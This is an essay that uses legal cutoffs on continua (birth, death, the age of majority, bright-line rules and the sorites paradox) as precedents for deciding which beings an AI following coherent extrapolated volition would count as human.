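# Legal cutoffs on biological continua as precedents for defining who is human

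## Why "human" may need a cutoff

A legal cutoff on a biological continuum is a point at which the law starts to treat a living being differently although the being has hardly changed. A continuum here means a property that varies by small steps with no natural break. Maturity, for example, develops gradually, yet in many countries people gain the right to vote and to sign a binding contract on their eighteenth birthday. Fetal development, dying and ancestry also vary by degrees, and legislators, judges and expert committees have drawn yes-or-no lines on all of them.

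Some writers on artificial intelligence propose that a very powerful AI should do what humanity as a whole would want. Anyone who built such a system would have to decide which beings count as human, and the word "human" may have a boundary as vague as that of "mature". The older legal cutoffs show how people have handled similar questions and what went wrong.

### A series with no natural break

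Philosophers call the underlying puzzle the sorites paradox, after the Greek *soros*, a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap, although they plainly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such an argument. The cases must be ordered along the dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only very slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

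A series for "human" can start from a thought experiment about the brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagined a person whose neurons give way to silicon chips, first one neuron, then two, then larger and larger groups. Each chip does exactly the job of the neuron it replaces, so the person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind who credits several earlier writers with versions of the story, wanted to know what happens to consciousness along the way. The same series works for membership of humanity. Call the ordinary person case 0, the person with one chip case 1, and the being with no neurons left case *n*, where *n* is about a hundred billion. Then:

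1. The person in case 0 is human.
2. For any case *k*, if the being in case *k* is human, so is the being in case *k* + 1.
3. Therefore the being in case *n* is human.

The second line is hard to deny, since it would be odd if a surgeon could make someone stop being human by swapping a single neuron. But the argument also works in reverse. If case *n* is a machine and we put the neurons back one at a time, no single neuron turns the machine into a human being, so the ordinary person in case 0 is not human either.

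Not everyone will find the forward conclusion absurd. Chalmers argues that the being at the end of the series would have the same conscious experiences as the person at the start. Someone persuaded of that might well call it a human being with an unusual brain, and would then see no paradox in this series. But the series can easily be extended. After replacing the neurons, devices could replace the rest of the body, and further steps could each slightly alter a memory or a desire until only a program for scheduling trains remained. Few people would call that program human, even though the added steps are as small as the earlier ones.

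Chalmers also considered the idea that consciousness disappears at one exact step. He wrote that any particular point, such as 50 or 25 percent neural, "would be quite arbitrary", and that the switch would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any that scientists have found. This is a good reason to doubt a hypothesis about nature, but a much weaker objection to a rule that people adopt, because a rule does not need to match a break in nature. A legislature could enact a cutoff of "at least half the original neurons", though it would have difficulty explaining why it chose half.

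The beings in the middle of the series are borderline cases because even competent speakers who knew every fact about them could not say whether the word "human" applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such cases from those in which people merely lack information. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and consult a chart of weight for height. He is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible inquiry would settle the matter. Similarly, a scan might show how many of a patient's neurons remain, but no scan could show whether that number is enough for the patient to count as human. Part of the explanation is that people leave their criteria undeveloped where they have seen no need for a decision, and they have not yet had to decide whether someone with half a silicon brain is human.

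On most views of vagueness, people choose a cutoff rather than discover it. Most theories that trace vagueness to the meanings of words imply that there is no fact about which case in a series is the last human one. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that an exact boundary exists but that nobody can know where it is. The disagreement makes little difference to someone drafting a rule, who cannot find an exact boundary on either view.

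The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "child". A speaker cannot make the word literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending to. Listeners would assume he was redefining it for a special purpose, and once he admits this, he no longer has to defend the cutoff as true. They can still ask whether the new definition is simple and fruitful, and how closely it follows ordinary usage. A rule that stopped counting people as human at their first implanted chip would fit ordinary usage badly, because it would exclude patients whom everyone regards as human.

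Adding a "partly human" status does not remove the difficulty of drawing a line. A middle category needs two cutoffs instead of one, and a sliding scale requires giving every being on it an exact number.

### What an AI would have to know

The best-known proposal of this type is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that an AI should do what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more, had thought longer, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts. CEV would make this kind of correction, and far deeper ones, for everyone at once, and the AI would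 act on the wishes that people then broadly shared.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes go into this calculation. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the term and sets the base as all humans now living. In Yudkowsky's own essay, the programmers begin with humanity's billions "as they exist today" and let the result determine whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees later. The main arguments for this base are that it is fair and that people could easily agree to it.

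Ordinary speakers get by without a rule for who counts as human. They can hedge, ask why the question matters, or decline to answer. A system that must calculate a result from the wishes of a set of beings does not have these options, because it has to either include or exclude each candidate's wishes. Its position resembles the forced march, a version of the sorites paradox in which a questioner leads a speaker along the series and demands a verdict at every step, although the speaker can still walk away.

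Yudkowsky requires a starting procedure that is "well-defined in an engineering sense", because nobody can ask humanity what it wants until there is a procedure for asking. Arbital has a similar requirement for the word "right", for which designers have to supply "an actual computable question in there, not a word". The same requirement would apply to the word "human".

An AI would still count some beings as human and leave out others even if its code contained no definition of "human". Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write CEV as an ordinary computer program and spoke of teaching it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. Such an AI might learn "human" from examples, as children do. The line would then depend on how the training happened to turn out, without anyone having chosen it and perhaps without anyone knowing where it was.

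An AI could also refer doubtful cases to a person. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer, instead of guessing, if it finds people's extrapolated wishes too unpredictable or contradictory. Designers could have it do the same when it is unclear whether someone counts as human, but the programmer would then have to decide without a rule.

The strongest reply is that a mistake in the base need not be permanent. Yudkowsky describes CEV as only a first step, whose result may rewrite the whole procedure, including the list of who counts. But beings left off the first list take no part in that revision, and they are added only if those already on it would, on reflection, want them added.

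How much this matters depends on how many individuals are unclear cases. A few thousand among eight billion people would hardly change the outcome, but a large class could. Arbital's article raises the possibility that counting the extrapolated wishes of other animals would let them outvote humans.

Even the simplest base requires drawing some lines. Arbital describes "the people who are still alive" as an obvious place to stop, then includes very young children and "retrievable cryonics patients (if any)". Cryonics patients are legally dead people whose bodies or heads are stored at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. "Very young" also leaves open when a life begins. Law has a good deal of experience with these questions about when a human life starts and ends.

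### What law decides instead

The law seldom treats being human as a matter of degree. The U.S. Congress' *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* (2002) shows its usual approach. The Act defines "person", "human being", "child" and "individual", for every Act of Congress and federal agency regulation, to include any infant "member of the species homo sapiens" born alive at any stage of development. An infant is born alive if it has completely left the mother's body and then shows breathing, a heartbeat, pulsation of the umbilical cord, or definite movement of voluntary muscles. This applies whether or not the cord has been cut, and whether the birth resulted from labor, cesarean section or abortion. The U.S. Code (2024) has the same wording in section 8 of title 1.

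Birth can take many hours, so Congress had to choose a moment within it. An infant that has partly emerged does not yet meet the definition. The drafters defined "born alive" in detail but left "member of the species homo sapiens" undefined. They could do so safely because no American court was likely to hear a case about a newborn whose species was in doubt. A final clause provides that nothing in the section affirms, denies, expands or contracts any legal status or right before an infant is born alive.

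So the statute doesn't help with the neuron series, in which everyone was born alive long ago. The same is true of most of the law in this area. It settles when a human being begins in law, when one has died, who is an adult and who belongs to a people, and both sides in these disputes normally assume that the individual is, or was, biologically human. The legal cases are therefore analogies for different parts of the AI question.

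Rules about birth, fetal viability and embryo research address when something still developing begins to count, and rules about death address when someone stops counting. The rules about death are the closest to the neuron series, because someone must decide which losses in the brain end a life. The match is imperfect, since a dying brain loses its functions, while in Chalmers' story every function continues in a different material.

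Adulthood is an analogy for a narrower question than who counts as human. A ten-year-old is fully human in law but cannot vote, so the age of majority concerns whose present wishes others must take at face value. Yudkowsky feared that an AI extrapolating a six-month-old's wishes in isolation might produce a strange "super-infant" with no desire to become a human adult, and he imagined that a future humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before choosing her own path. He raised similar doubts about people with brain damage and Alzheimer's disease.

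Law has often used ancestry to decide who belongs to a people. This is the analogy for descendants, meaning beings who come from humans through many small steps of mixture or alteration and who may claim to belong because of that ancestry. Some of these laws have used fractions of ancestry, which makes them the closest precedent for a test of being "part" human. The stakes differ, however, because someone who fails a tribe's membership test keeps the rights of a person, while a being outside the extrapolation base might have no other protection.

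### The vocabulary of rules

Speed limits illustrate most of the terms that lawyers use for such lines. To prevent dangerous driving, a law could forbid anyone to drive faster than 65 miles per hour. This is a bright line, a rule that applies a cutoff mechanically without judging the individual case, so the officer needs only a reading of the speed. The law could instead forbid driving faster than is reasonable. This is a standard, a rule in open terms that someone must apply case by case, so the officer or judge has to consider the fog, the traffic and the state of the brakes. When the question is a person's status, such as whether a particular teenager is mature enough to make a medical decision, the case-by-case method is called individual assessment.

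In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while whoever applies a standard gives it content afterwards. He treats a law's complexity as a separate question. A speed limit with separate figures for trucks, rain and darkness is more complicated than a single number, but a driver can still look it all up before setting out.

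Speed in this example is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the property the rule is meant to control, which is danger. Proxies produce two kinds of error. The 65 mph limit is overinclusive, meaning it covers cases outside its purpose, such as a careful driver doing 70 on an empty, dry road at noon. It is also underinclusive, meaning it misses cases within its purpose, such as a driver doing 60 in thick fog. Lawmakers often accept both kinds of error in exchange for a rule that is easy to apply and predict.

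The terms also apply to an AI's membership rule. Suppose designers adopted "every living member of the species Homo sapiens who has been born". That would be close to a bright line, with species as its proxy. To call the rule over- or underinclusive, a critic must first know what species is a proxy for, and people disagree about that more than they do about speed as a proxy for danger. If the purpose is to count every being that has wishes about the future, the rule is underinclusive because it leaves out chimpanzees, and perhaps the being at the far end of Chalmers' series. If the purpose is to give a say to those who could otherwise object to the project, the rule is overinclusive because it counts newborns, who cannot object.

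## Why law uses sharp lines, and what makes one arbitrary

A voting age of eighteen keeps out some thoughtful sixteen-year-olds and lets in some adults who know nothing about the candidates. In *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice*, Berg contrasts such rules with criminal trials. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but in theory they could get every verdict right, because each verdict depends on the facts of one case. A bright line guarantees some wrong results, so its defenders have to explain why those results are acceptable.

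### Berg's two conditions

Berg, a philosopher, argues that there is a good initial case for a bright line when officials cannot reliably judge individuals one at a time and one kind of mistake is morally worse than the other. She found both conditions in American rulings that limited the punishment of offenders under eighteen, and she thinks they hold in many other areas of law.

Berg's clearest example is drunk driving. Alcohol affects people differently depending on their age, weight and history of drinking, so it is hard to know who can still drive safely after two glasses of wine. Keeping a safe driver off the road is an inconvenience, while letting an unsafe one drive may kill somebody. Berg therefore concludes that the law needs a fixed blood-alcohol limit and that the limit should be strict.

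She reasons the same way about voting. Nobody can reliably judge each young person's political maturity, and democracies have seriously wronged competent citizens by excluding them, so she favors a fairly low voting age. She concedes that this example is more open to dispute, because some philosophers worry more about the harm incompetent voters do.

Unreliable judgment is a reason to stop deciding case by case. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, that is mainly a reason to err toward the less serious one, which officials can do without a sharp line. Criminal courts, for example, judge each case individually but favor acquittal by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The difference in how serious the mistakes are therefore matters more for where to put a line than for whether to have one.

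Berg thinks even honest and unbiased officials would need bright lines, because well-meaning experts still misread conflicting evidence and disagree about hard cases. She allows that "a world of computers, or of omniscient beings" might do without them, but considers such a world too unlike ours to guide us. An AI that judged people more accurately than any court would weaken this argument, but only for cases that have a correct answer, and borderline cases may not have one.

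### Notice, cost and restraint on officials

Sharp lines also let people know in advance how the law will treat them. Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* discusses the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's example of a rule against driving with bald tires. Tires lose their tread gradually, and Endicott holds that a vague law has no single right answer in some cases. If so, even an excellent lawyer could not tell a driver with half-worn tires whether driving on them was illegal. A minimum tread depth in millimeters would let the driver check with a gauge.

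Law also uses sharp lines because they cost less to apply. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compares legal commands by what they cost to write and to apply. Lawmakers who choose a voting age need to study maturity only once, whereas a law that gave the vote to anyone "mature enough" would require someone to study the maturity of every applicant. The case for a rule therefore gets stronger as the number of decisions grows, and that number is often very large. Kerr (2020), in *Line-Drawing*, notes that police in the United States make more than 50,000 traffic stops on a typical day. He points out that tailoring a rule to each case requires someone to establish the facts every time, which quickly becomes complicated and expensive.

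The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer says in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that writers often overstate the case for certainty and predictability, and he concentrates on how rules allocate power. When a legislature sets the voting age at eighteen, a polling clerk cannot turn away a nineteen-year-old for seeming childish, as the clerk could if the law required voters to be mature.

Berg cites research in which people were more likely to overestimate the age and culpability of Black juveniles than of white ones. Officials who only have to read a birth certificate have less room to make that mistake.

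Rules that restrain officials can still produce bad results, because the people who write them can also judge badly. Berg's example is mandatory minimum sentences in the United States. One drug dealer received 738 months in prison after carrying a gun he never used or displayed during his deals, while a terrorist who detonated a bomb in a public place received 235 months.

Vague wording can also be useful, because it lets lawmakers leave a question to someone who will know more. Silk discusses a version of this argument by the philosopher Scott Soames, who imagines an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park without saying whether a skateboard is a vehicle. A judge has good reason to allow skateboards if the council wanted to reduce pollution, but to ban them if it wanted to reduce accidents on crowded paths. Silk disputes what Soames infers about vagueness, but he accepts that lawmakers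 can use vague language to delegate hard cases. Delegating is most useful when a law is new and few doubtful cases have come up.

### Where to put the line

Suppose lawmakers have decided to use an age limit and want the one that does the least harm. Call a person qualified if they have the property the limit is meant to select for, such as enough maturity to vote. Let *p* be the share of an age group that is qualified, *a* the harm from wrongly excluding one qualified person, and *b* the harm from wrongly admitting one unqualified person.

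If the law admits the whole group, its only mistakes concern the unqualified, and the average cost per person is (1 − *p*)*b*. If the law excludes the whole group, its only mistakes concern the qualified, and the average cost is *pa*. Admitting the group is at least as good as excluding it when

(1 − *p*)*b* ≤ *pa*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *b*/(*a* + *b*).

In an invented example, 40, 55, 70 and 80 percent of people are qualified at ages 16, 17, 18 and 19. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *b*/(*a* + *b*) is one half, so the best cutoff is 17, the youngest age at which at least half the group is qualified. If wrongly admitting someone is twice as bad as wrongly excluding someone, then *b* = 2*a*, the required share rises to two thirds, and the best cutoff moves to 18. The table shows how bad the mistakes are in this second case for 100 people at each age, counting one wrongful exclusion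 as 1.

| Age | Qualified | Cost of admitting all 100 | Cost of excluding all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| 17 | 55 | 90 | 55 |
| 18 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 19 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

Both calculations use the same facts about young people, so the change from 17 to 18 comes entirely from a different view of how bad each mistake is. Two people can therefore agree on all the psychology and still want different voting ages.

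Some lawyers have proposed treating one kind of error as much worse than the other. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Berg cites his principle in support of leniency toward young offenders, though she does not rely on the number ten. In deciding which age groups should receive adult punishment, "qualified" means fully culpable. If punishing someone too harshly is ten times as bad as punishing someone too lightly, *b* = 10*a*, and courts should apply adult punishment to a group only if at least 10/11 of its members (about 91 percent) are fully culpable.

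The calculation assumes that the qualified share keeps rising with age. If the share fell among the very old, the same formula could support taking away their vote. Most people would reject this on grounds of equality, which *a* and *b* do not easily capture.

It also treats everyone as either qualified or unqualified, although maturity comes in degrees. Someone has to decide how much maturity is enough before anyone can estimate *p*, and that decision is itself a cutoff on a continuum. Kerr describes critics who complain that talk of line-drawing makes a dispute over values look like a technical choice. The same complaint applies to the formula unless its users say how they chose *a*, *b* and the meaning of "qualified".

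### When to judge individuals instead

Lawmakers could also test each person. Suppose the test misclassifies a fraction *e* of the qualified people and the same fraction of the unqualified people. Ignoring the cost of testing, the average harm per person is *e*(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). With *b* = 2*a* and 70 percent qualified, as at age 18 in the example, the harm is 1.3*ea* per person with testing and 0.6*a* if everyone is admitted. Testing therefore does less harm if *e* is below 0.6/1.3, or about 46 percent, an error rate only slightly better than that of a coin toss.

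At an age when 98 percent of people are qualified, admitting everyone results in an average loss of 0.04*a* per person, while testing results in a loss of 1.02*ea*, so testing is better only if *e* is below about 4 percent. Among 100 people of that age, a fairly good test that is wrong 10 percent of the time would, on average, wrongly exclude about ten of the 98 qualified people in order to catch the two who are unqualified.

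This is why testing is worthwhile near the cutoff but not far from it. At the exact cutoff, admitting everyone and excluding everyone do equal harm, and any test that is right more than half the time improves on both. Far above the cutoff, few people are unqualified, so most of the test's mistakes exclude qualified people whom a simple rule would have admitted. Far below it, most of the mistakes admit unqualified people whom a simple rule would have kept out. In the invented example, the test can be wrong up to 46 percent of the time at age 18 and still be worth using, but only 38 percent at 17 and 25 percent at 16.

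A fixed line can be better than individual judgment even when wrongly admitting someone is as bad as wrongly excluding them. If 98 percent of the people who meet the cutoff are qualified, admitting all of them is wrong 2 percent of the time, so testing each person is better only if the test is wrong less often than that.

Assuming a constant error rate favors testing, because an age group near the cutoff probably contains many people who are just above or just below the required maturity, and they are the hardest to classify. But mistakes about them may matter less, because someone just below the required maturity is unlikely to vote much worse than someone just above it.

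A law can combine a fixed cutoff with case-by-case judgment. Kelsey Shust drew on research into brain development to propose that courts always treat offenders under 18 as less culpable, and presume the same of offenders aged 18 through 25 unless the evidence in a case shows otherwise. Berg thinks this is better than individual hearings for juveniles. She also reports that many American states, including California, pair the blood-alcohol limit with a separate test of actual impairment, so a driver below the limit can still face punishment for driving badly.

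### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call a legal line arbitrary may object to the exact point where it is drawn, to the whole range in which that point falls, or to the proxy it uses.

The most familiar complaint about a sharp line is that its exact position is arbitrary. A person who turns eighteen the day after an election is no less mature than one who turned eighteen the day before. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic answer in his dissent in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman*, a 1928 U.S. Supreme Court tax case. Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100, but only if the loan ran for five years or more. A gas company complained that the state taxed a loan of 60 months and exempted an otherwise identical loan of 59 months. The majority agreed that this was arbitrary and struck down the tax.

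In a dissent joined by three other justices, Holmes wrote that when the law distinguishes night from day, or childhood from maturity, it has to draw a line somewhere. The line looks arbitrary when viewed alone, since it could just as well be a little to one side. But because there must be a line and no logic can fix it precisely, he argued, courts must accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

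The earlier example supports him. With 100 people at each of the four ages and *b* = 2*a*, a cutoff of 18 gives a weighted total of mistakes of 195. Moving it to 19 raises the total only to 205, while moving it to 16 raises it to 310. Near the best cutoff, a small move prevents nearly as many weighted mistakes as it causes, so arguing about a few months is rarely worthwhile. That doesn't help the person who misses an election by one day, but moving the cutoff would only shift the problem to someone with a different birthday.

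Justice Louis Brandeis wrote a separate dissent listing many similar lines that the Court had upheld. Inspectors had to visit mines with six workers but not those with five. A fire inspection law applied to hotels with 50 rooms but not those with 49. If a one-unit difference were enough to invalidate a rule, few numerical rules would be valid.

A complaint about the range is more serious. A voting age of 30 would be hard to defend with any plausible estimate of maturity, and it would fail Holmes's test. Critics can support this complaint with evidence about *p*, or by arguing that lawmakers weighed the two mistakes badly. They can also show that lawmakers copied the line from a rule with another purpose. Judges who dissented in the juvenile cases objected that eighteen had come partly from the ages for voting and the draft, which have no obvious connection with blame. Berg accepts that this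 is a weak reason for the number. She proposes finding a better-supported line, or several lines for different kinds of decision, but warns against refining them endlessly, because a rule with enough exceptions turns back into case-by-case judgment.

Moving the line does not help if the proxy is wrong. A rule that gave the vote only to people over a certain height would be equally bad whatever height it set. The majority in *Louisville Gas* similarly objected to the use of a loan's length, rather than to the number of years chosen. They accepted that length could affect the size of the tax, but saw no reason why it should decide whether a borrower paid any. Holmes thought length did mark a real difference between large loans on the money market, which easily escaped other taxes, and short loans to needy people who had mortgaged their homes.

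Holmes's test is therefore of limited use against an objection to the proxy, because someone who asks whether a line is close to a reasonable mark has already accepted what the line measures. The test is also a rule for courts reviewing legislation. A judge can use it to decide when to leave a line alone, but it is little help to someone who has to draw a new one.

### Lines drawn in the dark

In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the law professor Kolber (2021) raises a different objection to how lawyers draw lines. He asks us to imagine 100 women standing in order of height. Someone must say where the tall ones begin, without knowing whether "tall" means able to reach a certain shelf or able to play professional basketball. No one could answer sensibly without knowing what the line is for. Kolber thinks jurors are often in this position. They may have to decide whether a reckless driver who killed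 someone committed manslaughter or murder, a difference of degree, but courts usually do not let them know what sentence each verdict carries.

Judges sometimes ignore the consequences even when they know them. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. The law set a minimum of thirty years in prison for "using" such a weapon in a drug crime, and the justices held that the trade counted as "using" it in the ordinary sense of the word. Kolber objects that they gave no explicit thought to whether a trade deserved thirty years. He thinks that when it is doubtful whether conduct counts as "using" a weapon, judges should take the severity of the sentence into account.

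A legal line can also move without anyone deciding to move it. At common law, the older English judge-made law, police needed no warrant to arrest someone for a felony, but kidnapping was then only a misdemeanor. Over the centuries "felony" came to cover many more crimes, and in *United States v. Watson* (1976) the justices applied the old rule to a man accused of possessing stolen mail. Kolber suggests that it would have been more faithful to the old rule to ask how serious a crime it was meant to cover. He grants that the modern distinction between felonies and misdemeanors is easy for police to use. If an AI's instructions simply said "humans", their meaning could shift in the same way if people began to use the word more broadly or more narrowly.

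Kolber's more general remedy is to make laws smoother, so that a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the result. A law is bumpy when a small change in the facts sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes has none. Many American jurisdictions used to deny all compensation to an accident victim who was even slightly at fault. Most now reduce the award according to the victim's share of the fault, which is much smoother. Brandeis gave an example of a bumpy law in his *Louisville Gas* dissent. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir who received $10,000 kept $9,700, while an heir who received $10,001 kept only $9,600.96, because the extra dollar raised the rate on the whole sum from 3 to 4 percent.

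According to Kolber, the advantage of smoothness is that a slightly misplaced line causes only a slight error. That is true for each individual, but the total error may be no smaller. Suppose the weight of a person's vote grew by one eighth a year, from nothing at age 14 to a full vote at 22. If lawmakers mistakenly started the scale a year late, everyone aged 15 to 22 would lose an eighth of a vote. If they mistakenly raised an ordinary voting age from 18 to 19, every 18-year-old would lose a whole vote. If the age groups are the same size, the total loss is the same. Smoothing spreads the loss over more people, which is better if one large loss is worse than eight small ones. That seems likely for prison sentences, where a sharp line might make one person serve decades too long.

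Kolber does not want to smooth every law. In an earlier article he acknowledged that the cost of deciding cases and the need for notice and limits on discretion may justify some bumpy laws. Some legal results are also hard to divide. Avlana Eisenberg is more skeptical of smoothing. According to the *Introduction* to the 2021 journal issue that included *Line Drawing in the Dark*, her contribution argues that parts of criminal law, such as the difference between prison and other penalties, are hard to smooth.

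### Cases that nobody can rank

Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, offer a deeper reply to Kolber, which is that smoothing needs an order that often does not exist. It seems fair to give a defendant 60 percent of the benefit of self-defense if the case is 60 percent of the way to being self-defense, but they argue that cases in the middle usually cannot be placed on such a scale, even roughly. In their view, this is why courts treat each case as wholly one thing or the other.

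Their best example, from Endicott, concerns the word "crowd". A thousand people are scattered across Hyde Park, and six angry people stand close together outside a government building. Both groups might be borderline crowds. If a seventh person joins the six, that group becomes more of a crowd, but it does not follow that it is now more of a crowd than the thousand in the park. The word depends on both number and density, and no rule sets how much density makes up for having fewer people.

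Attempts to measure inequality run into similar trouble, because plausible ways of ranking societies conflict. Katz and Sandroni borrow a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which each of 1,000 people lives either very well or poorly. At first one person is poor, then two, and so on until 999 are. One could argue that inequality gets steadily worse, because more people have a complaint, or that it steadily improves, because being the only one left behind is the worst position of all. One could also argue that it gets worse until half the people are poor and then improves as the society becomes more uniform again, or that every stage is equally bad because each society tolerates the same kind of unfairness.

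Katz and Sandroni compare these disputes to a committee that wants to hire about six people from 100 candidates. Every member accepts the same three and rejects the same ninety, but they disagree about the other seven. There may be no fair way to rank the seven, because majority votes can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The committee can defend hiring only the three whom everyone accepts, or all ten whom at least one member accepts. Katz and Sandroni admit that the choice between three and ten will be rather ad hoc. Similarly, a drafter who could not rank the doubtful candidates for "human" could still include only those everyone agrees are human, or include all the doubtful ones as well.

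They apply their argument even to the series from an unfertilized egg to a newborn, which looks perfectly ordered. They grant that the biology changes continuously, but deny that value rises steadily with it. They write that two newborns are worth more than one, but that two unfertilized or just-fertilized eggs are not worth more than one, and that surplus eggs are worse than useless because someone must discard them. This example is less convincing than the crowd example. Many people reject the claim that an extra fertilized egg has no value. And even if two eggs are worth no more than one, a single egg could be worth less than a single newborn.

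The argument does not defeat Kolber's proposal everywhere. A tax on loans can rise with their length in months, which is easy to rank. Negligence is harder to measure, and Katz and Sandroni list several conflicting ways to do it, yet most American courts now divide fault between the two sides in an accident and reduce the award accordingly. An imperfect ranking may be better than none. An all-or-nothing verdict does not avoid the difficulty, because the court still has to put each doubtful case on one side of the line.

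When people can't be ranked by a trait, lawmakers can rank them by a proxy instead. Of two seventeen-year-olds, one may reason well but act on impulse, while the other is cautious but easily led. There may be no answer to which is more mature, but they can still be ordered by birth date. The neuron series also has an order, because Chalmers imagined replacing neurons one at a time. Real candidates for being counted as human might differ in several respects at once. One might have an artificial brain and all the memories of an ordinary life, and another a natural brain and heavily altered genes. Counting their original neurons would rank them, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the one with more original neurons was more human.

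## Age of majority: a number in place of maturity

The age of majority is the age at which someone becomes an adult for most purposes of civil law, such as signing contracts and owning land. Legislators who set it are using age as a proxy for maturity. It was 21 in English law for centuries, and England's colonies inherited that number. It is now 18 in England and in most of the United States.

### Why it was 21

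The usual explanation for setting the age of majority at 21 is the weight of armor. Hansard's *HL Deb 22 November 1967 vol 286 cc1047-134* (1967) records a peer reading aloud an account of the number's medieval origins, written that year by a British government committee under the judge John Latey. According to the committee, the general age of majority in Britain and northern Europe was 15 from the ninth to the eleventh century. Mounted knights then became more important, and their armor and horses got heavier. By the time of Magna Carta, in 1215, the age had risen to 21 for people who held land in return for knight service. The committee found "strong authority" for linking this rise to the strength a man needed to hold up a suit of armor while lifting a lance or sword. Over the following centuries, 21 became the age of majority for everyone.

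Michael Stewart, the minister who opened the Commons debate in Hansard's *HC Deb 20 November 1967 vol 754 cc956-1028* (1967), thought the medieval rules had made good sense. A merchant's son came of age when he could measure cloth and count money, the skills he would need in his work. The trouble came later, when 21, an age tied to fighting with a lance, applied to people who would never use one. The number stayed the same after the reason for it had disappeared, much as the word "felony" in Kolber's example of the old arrest rule stayed the same while the crimes it covered changed.

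Even a fixed age was sometimes hard to apply. Feudal wards could claim their inheritance at 21, but they first had to prove their age. The historian Joel Hurstfield found this procedure no more reliable than the official inquiry into a dead landholder's estate, which was also untrustworthy.

By the time of the American contract treatises, lawyers defended 21 as the age of majority only on the ground that the law needed some number. In *The Law Of Contracts*, Page called the rule arbitrary and quoted the familiar reply that the law "cannot measure the individual capacity in each case as it arises".

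### Britain moves to 18

The eleven members of Latey's committee agreed that people should be able to make a will, own land, act as trustees and get a passport on their own at 18. Nine also wanted 18-year-olds to be able to marry without their parents' consent and make binding contracts, but the other two dissented.

Stewart supported the majority, mainly because he believed young people now grew up sooner. They were certainly bigger, and one boarding school had to rebuild because a changing room that once held twenty boys no longer could. Young people also earned, saved and spent more than their parents had at that age, and Chancery judges found it hard to justify making anyone between 18 and 21 a ward of court.

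The evidence about maturity was weaker than Stewart made it sound. Lord Henley, who opened the Lords debate and supported all 52 recommendations, doubted that young people were maturing earlier, except that fewer were held back by bad food and poor conditions. Another peer said there was no proven connection between earlier puberty and responsibility. He also pointed out that the school-leaving age was about to rise from 15 to 16. With majority at 18, young people would have two years of experience outside school before becoming adults, instead of six. These points could reasonably have been used to argue for keeping 21.

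A better argument, which did not depend on whether 18-year-olds were wise, was that the old cutoff did little good. Stewart conceded that marriages between people aged 18 to 20 failed unusually often. But those marriages had taken place under a law that already required a parent's or magistrate's consent, so the requirement had not prevented them.

The committee also considered a sliding scale for contracts, with the most protection at 18, less at 19 and less again at 20. This is the kind of smoothing Kolber recommends. The committee rejected it because shopkeepers and lenders would ignore the steps and treat every customer under 21 alike, so the scale would be of little use.

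None of this explains why the age chosen was 18 rather than 17 or 19. Part of its appeal was that other laws already used it. Henley noted that 18-year-olds could drink in public, fight in wars and drive, and asked why they should not marry and make contracts too. The attorney general announced the following spring that the government accepted most of the committee's recommendations, as recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 10 April 1968 vol 762 cc1401-8* (1968). Section 1 of the *Family Law Reform Act 1969* (1969) then lowered the age of majority to 18. In Australia, the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Report 6* endorsed the same change and gave little weight to the historical reasons for 21.

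The committee had deliberately left out the voting age, but Henley and Stewart expected the new age of majority to affect it. Parliament lowered the voting age to 18 in 1969 as well. According to *A coming of age* (2021), a history of the reform, Britain was the first country to do so, and not because of popular pressure. There had been little demand for the new age of majority either, and Henley's daughters told him he was "barking up the wrong tree".

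### Old enough to fight

In the United States, the argument for 18 was mostly about war. During the Vietnam War the government drafted men at 18, though most states did not let them vote until 21. Congress lowered the voting age in 1970, but the Supreme Court held in *Oregon v. Mitchell* that it could do so only for federal elections. States then faced the expense of keeping separate records for voters aged 18 to 20. In 1971 they took only about three months to ratify the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which forbids denying citizens 18 or older the vote because of age.

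Supporters of lowering the voting age to 18 used the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". It is more convincing as a claim about fairness than about ability. A good soldier may be a poor judge of economic policy, but a government that can send people to die should let them help choose it. If the claim is about fairness, 18 is not a proxy for maturity, and evidence about brain development could not show that the cutoff is wrong.

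### One age or several

Critics have long complained that the law sets different age limits for different activities. The Spectator (1966) called Britain's rules "anomalous, haphazard and incoherent". A person could ride a motorcycle at 16, drive a car at 17 and buy a drink at 18. Cinemas charged adult prices from age 14 but admitted no one under 16 to X-rated films.

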